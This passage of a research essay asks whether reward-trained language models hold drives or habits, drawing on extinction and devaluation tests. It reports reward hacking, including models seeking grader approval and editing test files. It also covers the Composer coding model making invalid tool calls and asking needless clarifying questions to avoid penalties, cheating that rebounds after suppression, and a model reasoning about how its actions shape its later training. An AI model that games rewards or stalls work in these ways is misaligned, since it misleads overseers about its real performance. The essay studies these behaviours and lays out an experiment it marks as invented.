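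The explanation of habit as a stored value built up by rewarded presses doesn't carry over well either. Training a model to copy recorded responses involves no reward, yet it often produced more repetition than reinforcement learning did. Even after reinforcement learning, about two thirds of Qwen3-4B's responses in the shop, and a far larger share elsewhere, did not repeat the old action.

Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing some low-scoring responses with a different task during reinforcement learning and training the model against those pairings as well. Repetition in the shop fell from 34.8 to 28.4 per cent. The rigidity therefore results partly from how often training encourages the model to attend to the task.

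### Suppressed or erased

A behaviour can disappear while the drive behind it remains. The late o3 checkpoint broke only 9 per cent of its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but it was still working for the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training could likewise teach a reward-seeking model what graders look for without changing its preferences.

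Researchers can check whether a trace of an apparently lost tendency remains by training the model on the original material again. If the tendency was only suppressed, the model should relearn it faster than a model that never had it would learn it. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings" and treat it as a sign that some trace of the earlier learning survived.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) has the control groups the test needs, although it studies knowledge and not a drive. Its speech-recognition models were trained on German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. They later relearned German faster than models that had never heard it. They also relearned it faster than models that had switched from English to French learned it, so the advantage did not come simply from having learned some language before French. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed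 the earliest layers.

Experiments on unwanted tendencies in language models have given less consistent results. He, Jiang and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat (*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, 2026), using examples of following hints planted in multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed endorsement of a wrong answer. When a hint was added to questions the model got right without it, the model switched to the planted answer 26.1 per cent of the time before this training and 70.3 per cent after.

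The researchers then tried to remove the cheating. Training the model to copy 1,000 properly reasoned answers cut the cheating rate to 5.9 per cent. A method called GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and rewards correct ones over planted ones, cut it to 6.6 per cent. After 2,000 new examples of cheating, the rates rose back to 35.5 and 36.3 per cent.

That looks like a suppressed tendency resurfacing, but a model that had never cheated would also learn something from 2,000 examples of cheating. The original model followed the hints 26.1 per cent of the time, so much of the rebound only returned the model to its starting point. The same caution applies to another of their results, in which 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the treated models' rates to 11.1 and 12.4 per cent, still less than half the original rate.

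A second experiment included the missing comparison. Training on insecure computer code can make a model give harmful answers to quite unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. He and colleagues produced it in GPT-OSS-20B, removed it with general safety training, and then trained the model on insecure code again. They also gave the code to the original model for the first time. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged to be misaligned:

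| Model | Before the code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Treated by copying safe answers | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Treated by brief copying, then GRPO | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Treated by brief copying, then PEARL | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, starts some of the model's answers partway through a bad response and rewards the model for recovering. Ordinary reward training seldom reaches such points once most of the model's answers are good, so it has little chance to correct the model's behavior there.

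In every treated model, misalignment returned more slowly than the original model first acquired it, which is the opposite of savings. The tendency may still have survived the treatment, because safety training might make any model more resistant to training on insecure code, and that resistance could hide a remaining trace. To test this, researchers would have to give the same safety training to a model that had never been misaligned, then compare how quickly the two models become misaligned when trained on insecure code.

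Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models relearned a behaviour faster than they had first learned it, and faster still if the first round of training had been longer. They trained models to produce safe answers, misaligned answers, or positive or negative film reviews, trained them in the opposite direction until their behaviour matched its starting level, and then repeated the first kind of training. For safety and film reviews, the match was within half a percentage point.

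After 1,024 steps of training on safe answers and a full reversal, Gemma-2-2B was as safe in tests as a copy that had never seen those answers, but it still gave them a higher probability. Its average log-probability for the answers was −1.04 per token, compared with −1.38 for the copy, so each token was about 1.4 times as likely on average.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen by splitting the probability of each answer $y$:

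$$\pi(y)=S\,\tilde\pi^{+}(y)+(1-S)\,\tilde\pi^{-}(y)$$

$S$ is the chance that the model shows the behaviour, $\tilde\pi^{+}$ is the spread of probability over the answers that show it, and $\tilde\pi^{-}$ is the spread over the rest. A behavioural test measures only $S$. In an invented example, two models each give harmful advice 10 per cent of the time. One uses ten phrasings, each 1 per cent of the time, and the other uses a single phrasing 9 per cent of the time. If each answer has its own adjustable weight, one small training step towards that phrasing raises $S$ about nine times as much in the second model as in the first.

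Researchers have also found signs of incomplete removal inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), about 35 steps of training on good data realigned a misaligned model according to the main score, but some other measures took much longer to recover. In one case, an internal feature that the researchers call the "toxic persona" weakened but did not return to its original level. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) similarly found that retraining for safety undid only part of the damage and often made the model slightly less useful.

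Some of the disagreement may come from how long the removal lasted. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned to generate sequences from several levels of rules and were then trained on data in which some of those rules no longer applied. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but at that stage they could relearn most of them much faster than a new network could learn them. After much longer training, this advantage was gone. The rules therefore seem to have been suppressed at first and close to erased later, although the networks didn't use them at either stage.

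The exception was the lowest level of rules, which took longer to relearn than to learn the first time because the network first had to undo the suppression. The models that He and colleagues treated may have been slow to become misaligned again for the same reason. If so, a slow return would be poor evidence that a tendency has gone.

### The missing evidence on extinction

None of these experiments on language models stopped the reward for a learned behaviour while learning continued, as Skinner's jammed dispenser did. He et al. installed the cheating by giving the model examples to copy, and removed it by training a better answer in its place. Huang et al. used copying throughout. Højmark et al. studied a tendency that reward had strengthened, but didn't try to remove it.

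Penalising cheating during training can fail to remove it. When He and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with GRPO alone, the model still cheated 74.8 per cent of the time. If all four sampled answers to a question cheat, they receive the same score, and the update does not reduce the cheating. The rate fell to 1.3 per cent when the model was first briefly trained to copy good answers, which gave GRPO differently scored answers to compare.

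*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) comes closest to a classical extinction test. It used linear transformers, a simplified relative of the networks behind language models, and presented a cue first with an outcome and then without it. Presenting the cue alone removed 97 per cent of the learned response when the network updated its memory of the sequence with a rule that corrects prediction errors, but none when the rule only strengthened associations. In animals, an extinguished response often comes back after a rest, but the trained networks showed no such recovery. The responses were simple associations between a cue and an outcome, and the network did not have to work for the outcome.

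Redwood's models would suit a proper test because reward training made them seek the grader's approval more strongly, and the unmodified originals are available for comparison. An experimenter could continue training several copies, some with scores that reward honest solutions and others with no scores, though without scores the usual update might change nothing. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' measurement on frozen checkpoints from each copy would show whether the tendency to seek the grader's approval had weakened or the models had only stopped editing test files. Finally, running the original training on the copies and on an unmodified model would show how much of the tendency had survived.

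## Updating the weights during a test

An extinction test needs a model that keeps learning while the reward is missing. Several methods can now change a language model's weights while it is in use. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) places them in a fast-growing area between using a model with frozen weights and ordinary training. They differ in which weights change, what signal changes them and how long the change lasts, and not all of them provide a live reward channel.

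### Weights that last for one text

In test-time training, a model adjusts a small part of itself to the text it is reading, and nobody scores it. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The adjustable numbers, called fast weights, form a small network inside the model that works as a memory. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$. It then updates the memory and looks something up in it:

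$$W_i = W_{i-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W\,\mathcal L\big(f_{W_{i-1}}(k_i),\,v_i\big),\qquad o_i=f_{W_i}(q_i)$$

Here $f_W$ is the small network with fast weights $W$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far the network's output for the key is from the value, so the update makes the network more likely to return the value the next time it is given the key. The lookup result $o_i$ goes to the rest of the model.

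The next word can also supply the signal. A prompt already contains these next words, so *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates the fast weights from the prompt before the model writes anything. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses the final matrix in some of the model's existing blocks as fast weights, rather than adding a new network. This improved the performance of a 4-billion-weight model on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

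Fast weights belong to a single sequence of text. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) contrasts them with slow weights, which hold what the model learned in training and stay fixed while it processes the text. A fresh start clears the fast weights along with the context, so for questions about drives they count as context, despite their name. They can carry a live reward channel if the text records how the model's actions turned out, but not if the text is, for example, a novel. According to the survey, some systems also have a periodic "sleep" phase that moves material from the context into lasting weights, where a fresh start no longer removes it.

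Models in public use already have something close to fast weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) notes that the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 series keep a matrix of numbers that changes as they read, under a version of what engineers call the delta rule. If the memory is a single matrix and $\mathcal L$ is half the squared error, the update above becomes that rule:

$$W_i=W_{i-1}+\eta\,(v_i-W_{i-1}k_i)\,k_i^{\top}$$

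The bracketed term is a prediction error. In *Attention as Conditioning*, this rule removed nearly all of a learned response when the cue appeared without its outcome. With ordinary attention, the response fell by 50 per cent in the same test, and that figure depended only on the proportion of trials without the outcome. A model whose memory uses this rule might therefore unlearn an association within a conversation while everything it acquired in training stays the same.

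### Reward from the model's own votes

Test-time reinforcement learning changes the slow weights, and it does use a reward. The problem is where to get one, since a set of test questions comes without answers. The method that *CoRE* (2026) and several other papers build on uses a majority vote among the model's own answers, as Jiang and colleagues did. *TTVS* (2026) writes the reward $r_i$ for answer $a_i$ as:

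$$y^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[a_i=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbb 1[a_i=y^*]$$

Here $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $y^*$ is the winner of the vote. Suppose eight attempts at a problem give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The five attempts that gave 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, even if the right answer is 15. The update then makes 12 more likely. This change to the weights remains after a fresh start, whereas Jiang and colleagues put the result of the vote in the prompt, where a fresh start removes it.

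Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the vote. Eight attempts may be an unrepresentative sample, which more attempts would correct. But the answer the model tends to give most often may also be wrong, however many attempts it makes, and in general no method can detect this without outside information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, warn that voting often produces confirmation bias. Later methods weight the votes by the model's confidence or discard doubtful ones, but most still depend on how often each answer appears, according to *MS-TTRL* (2026). The updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time, as *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found.

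This is a live reward channel, but a strange one, because it rewards the model only for agreeing with itself. It would hardly satisfy Sutton, who wants events in the world to correct the agent. It is also a poor way to study how a drive begins. If majority voting turned a model's slight aversion to tedious work into a strong one, the experiment would show that voting can amplify an aversion, but it would not explain where the slight aversion came from.

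### Learning from users

In continual fine-tuning, a model goes through repeated rounds of ordinary training on its new experience. The software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that begins with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it performs no worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

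Each user still works with a fixed checkpoint, and the outcomes change the next one. Whether Composer has a live reward channel therefore depends on the time period considered. Reward doesn't change the weights during a ten-minute conversation, but it updates them several times a day.

Composer also learned some unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Its editing rate fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

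Reaching the same result by two routes looks rather like a drive to avoid bad scores. But the updates could have strengthened each route as a separate habit, without the model representing scores. Testing this would require taking a frozen checkpoint and changing what it believed about the penalty, much as Højmark and colleagues did with their synthetic documents. If Composer then wrote the risky edits immediately, the case for a drive would be much stronger.

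The examples with broken requests had no score and were discarded, so they caused no update that could weaken the behaviour. Meanwhile, penalties for ordinary failures made those failures less likely, which left more probability for broken requests.

### Why stopping the reward may change nothing

Many trainers now compare several replies to the same prompt, as in the GRPO method that He and colleagues used. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the usual formula for the advantage of reply $g$:

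$$A_g=\frac{R_g-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

$R_g$ is the reply's score, and $\operatorname{std}(R)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores in the group differ. Suppose training has taught a model to use a certain tool, and the trainers then stop rewarding it. The model uses the tool in each of four replies and scores 0 every time. Each score's difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so standard programs set the advantage to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. A variant in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) skips the division, and its advantage is also 0.

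Four scores of 1 would also leave the weights unchanged, so under this rule always getting the reward has the same effect as never getting it. Trainers know this problem as wasted computing. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between performance and the share of problems on which every attempt failed.

Other methods train a second network to predict the score. If that network expects 0.8 and the reply earns 0, the advantage is:

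$$A=R-V=0-0.8=-0.8$$

$V$ is the predicted score. The update now makes the unrewarded reply less likely, which is closer to what happens in an animal. A rat that expects a pellet and gets none immediately has a negative prediction error, because its expectation comes from past experience, not from a comparison with three other presses made at the same moment.

Even so, the behaviour may not decline for good. The prediction usually belongs to the prompt, so any other reply that earns 0 also gets an advantage of −0.8. Take again the invented model in which a single weight $w$ sets the probability of a choice through $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, with a step size of 1, and let it use the tool 95 per cent of the time. An unrewarded use of the tool changes $w$ by $-0.8\times0.05=-0.04$. An unrewarded alternative changes it by $+0.8\times0.95=+0.76$. On average, the changes cancel:

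$$0.95\times(-0.04)+0.05\times0.76=0$$

Each time the tool fails, $w$ falls slightly, until the model happens to try something else. When that fails too, $w$ rises again. It declines reliably only if an alternative does better than the tool.

Pressing a lever takes a rat effort, and resting does not. A small penalty for using a tool could play the same role for a model, and with group normalisation its size hardly matters. Suppose each use of the tool carries a penalty of 0.1 and three of four replies use it, so the scores are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0. The mean is −0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.043, which gives the three replies an advantage of −0.58 and the fourth +1.73. A penalty of 1 would produce the same advantages. Withdrawing a reward could therefore have no effect, or it could let a small penalty that the reward used to outweigh suppress the behaviour as strongly as a large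 one would.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports a test in which the models' weights were updated. Schulz trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. Pairs of copies then played the game with reward learning switched on. One copy usually earned a reward for that same answer. The other, the yoked copy, received the first copy's rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Either copy received a penalty of 0.2 for answering B on the first turn.

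The copies whose rewards followed their answers gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The yoked copies gave it in only 634 and answered "A, then A" in 2,369, although they were rewarded in about nine in ten plays. The cost was the only consequence of their own answers, and it was enough to undo what they had learned. The result shows that the number of rewards can matter less than whether they depend on the action, though it isn't extinction in the strict sense, because the rewards kept coming and Schulz had first taught the answer by example.

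A behaviour also has to occur before training can weaken it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that artificial traits became more common when they coincided with high reward, even though the reward was for something else. A trait that appeared in none of the available replies could not become more or less common. If safety training has stopped a model from showing some tendency, further training, with or without reward, may not affect whatever remains of it.

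Many training set-ups include a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, the reference. When all the advantages are 0, that penalty is the only thing left in the update. For the model with a single weight, using the standard KL measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, it gives:

$$\Delta w=-\beta\,p(1-p)\,(w-w_{\text{ref}})$$

$\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $w_{\text{ref}}$ is the weight in the reference model. If the reference is the model from before reward training, the penalty moves the behaviour back towards its old rate once no reward opposes it. On a graph this would look just like extinction, but it would happen equally to a drive, a habit or a turn of phrase, and the formula does not depend on what the model did or what it received. If the reference is the trained model, $w=w_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight does not change. An extinction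 study should therefore switch the penalty off, or at least run a comparison without it.

### A devaluation test for a language model

Schulz and Scheuber outline an outcome-devaluation test for a language-model agent. Researchers would train two identical copies of the agent with rewards, one briefly and one at length. They would then either set an outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tell the copies that the outcome is now worthless, and test both without feedback. The following experiment extends this outline, and it and all its numbers are invented.

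1. **Train.** An agent has four tools. One delivers copper tokens, another delivers silver tokens, and the remaining two deliver nothing. At the end of each episode the agent hands in its tokens at an exchange, where either kind is worth 1 point. Training continues until the agent picks the copper tool 48 per cent of the time and the silver tool 48 per cent. Half the runs swap the tools, in case the model happens to like one name.
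2. **Copy and freeze.** The experimenter saves the weights and makes several identical copies.
3. **Devalue copper.** One copy gets further training at the exchange only, with tokens handed to it for free. Silver still earns 1 point and copper earns 0, and no tools appear. A control copy gets the same amount of training at an exchange where both metals keep their value and only buttons are worthless. A third copy keeps its weights, and its prompt states that copper is now worthless.
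4. **Test.** With the weights frozen again, each copy makes one choice in each of 1,000 new conversations. It receives no tokens and no points.
5. **Withhold, then restore.** Updates resume on copies that skipped the devaluation, with no tokens from any tool. Later the tokens return.

These are the percentages of choices that would go to the copper tool under three explanations of the agent's behaviour. With 1,000 conversations, chance would change each figure by only one or two percentage points.

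| Test | Goal-directed drive | Habit | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before devaluation | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Copper devalued by training at the exchange | 8 | 47 | 47 |
| The same copy, told that the two tools have swapped tokens | 86 | 47 | 47 |
| Copper devalued only by a notice in the prompt | 8 | 47 | 8 |

Like the rats with the spoiled food, an agent with a drive avoids the copper tool even though using it has never gone badly, while an agent acting from habit continues as before. The agent in the last column follows whatever its prompt says about copper, perhaps because it takes the notice as a request, and the training at the exchange never affects its choice of tool.

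The swap tests whether the training has spread from copper to the tool. If the exchange taught the agent to avoid anything connected with copper, the agent might avoid the tool by association, and it would still choose the tool only about 8 per cent of the time after being told of the swap. An agent that wants valuable tokens should instead reverse its choice. The notice in the prompt can't distinguish a drive from a context effect, because both would produce a rate of 8 per cent and both would return to 48 per cent once the notice was removed.

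The test then stops delivering tokens. With group-normalised updates and no penalty for using a tool, the two token tools should keep their combined 96 per cent share in new conversations, for the reasons already given. If their share falls to 30 per cent late in a long conversation but returns to 96 per cent in the next, the record of failures in the context caused the fall.

To get a lasting decline, the experimenter adds a small penalty for using each tool and an option to stop. Suppose use of the two tools then falls to 30 per cent, even in new conversations. The agent may have lost its drive for tokens, or it may only have given up on two tools that no longer work. Before restoring anything, the experimenter freezes a copy of the agent and tells it that a third tool, which never used to deliver anything, now delivers silver. If the drive has survived, the copy might choose that tool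 in 75 per cent of conversations. If the agent only ever used the old tools out of habit, the copy should choose the third tool no more often than the original, untrained model does given the same prompt, say 30 per cent.

Finally, the experimenter rewards use of the old tools again. Suppose the agent returns to 96 per cent after 20 updates, having first needed 100. This faster relearning would mean that something had survived, but a drive and a habit would both produce it. The experimenter should also restore the reward at several points, because relearning in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* took longer after longer periods of intervening training.

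Fast relearning might also come from a general readiness to learn. After the button game, Schulz gave every copy a similar game with new answer words. Copies whose rewards had depended on their answers improved more than their yoked twins in all eight pairs, by 4.02 percentage points of expected reward after costs. On two of the four answers the new game could require, they started behind their twins but still learned faster. In a second experiment, both copies in each pair trained on the same preset answers and received the same number of rewards. The copies whose rewards followed one particular answer again learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points.

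So the agent with the token tools should also learn to use new tools for an unrelated reward. If it learns those five times faster as well, its return to the old tools is little evidence about copper or silver. Schulz also cleared the prompt and reset the optimiser before the new task, so that only the weights could carry anything over. Resetting the optimiser matters when reward stops, because an optimiser that averages over past updates can keep moving the weights for a while after the updates reach zero.

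### What else could produce the same rates

A language model has probably read about rats that stop pressing a lever for spoiled food and people who stop collecting worthless money, so it might make the choice that fits the story. Schulz and Scheuber examined an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 scored as anxious on a questionnaire after reading accounts of traumatic events, then as less anxious after reading a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, so the scores could not show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was continuing a familiar kind of text.

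For a change that training has put into the weights, they propose a "told copy", which is the model from before the training with the training history in its prompt. In the token experiment, the original model would read a full account of the four tools and the exchange, then choose. If it also picked the copper tool 8 per cent of the time, reading about the training would have had as much effect as going through it. If it did not, the training had probably added something, provided the told copy could use such a description in a separate task. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that induced or measured psychological states in machines, and no study of a model trained on text had run a test that ruled out this explanation.

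Schulz and Scheuber's standard is stricter than the question about drives requires, because they ask whether a machine shares a process with human patients. An agent might learn from books to stop working for worthless things and still do so in every new conversation, by whatever means suit the case. That tendency would still be a drive, even though it came from books. The told copy is therefore mostly evidence about whether these rewards created the tendency or only gave it tokens to work for. They put more trust in silencing the part of a network that links a cue directly to a response, since the input then stays the same and text can't explain the difference. They add that current networks rarely have parts that separate so neatly.

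Lost ability is easy to mistake for lost motivation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect what an agent can't do, and it gives its agent ordinary capability tests before looking for goals. In the token experiment, the experimenter can check for lost ability by telling the agent to use the copper tool and asking it what each tool delivers. The two useless tools also help distinguish the cases, because an agent that no longer cares about tokens should stop, whereas a confused one should start picking tools at random. The opposite mistake is possible too, since Composer's broken requests looked like incompetence but were a product of the reward.

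Persistence is also ambiguous evidence of a drive. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether an agent would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, which is a natural sign of wanting the tower. It also cautions that models asked for the same output many times can get stuck in a loop, so counting repetitions can't distinguish habit from deliberate effort. Testing a single choice in each new conversation avoids this problem.

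A model might also choose its actions with its future training in mind. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions could affect later updates.

Any further training can also cause ordinary forgetting. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model trained with automatically checked rewards scored 50.44 out of 100 on questions about passages in Indian languages. A second round, with a judge supplying the reward, lowered the score to 17.67, though this training was not meant to remove the skill. A third round used no task reward and trained the model to match the word probabilities of its first-round version, and the score rose to 47.13. Forgetting could also explain a fall in the use of the copper tool during unrewarded training.

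*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes models that suddenly fail to recall old facts while learning new ones, recover the old facts while still training only on the new ones, and later lose them for good. The early failure comes from a shift that moves all the old memories in the same direction, which makes them inaccessible but leaves them intact. Without a control, an experimenter who saw this pattern in a drive test would report the dip as extinction and the rebound as spontaneous recovery. To check for this, the experimenter can train a copy of the model for equally long on neutral material. If the copy's use of the token tools dips and recovers on the same schedule, the missing reward did not cause the pattern.
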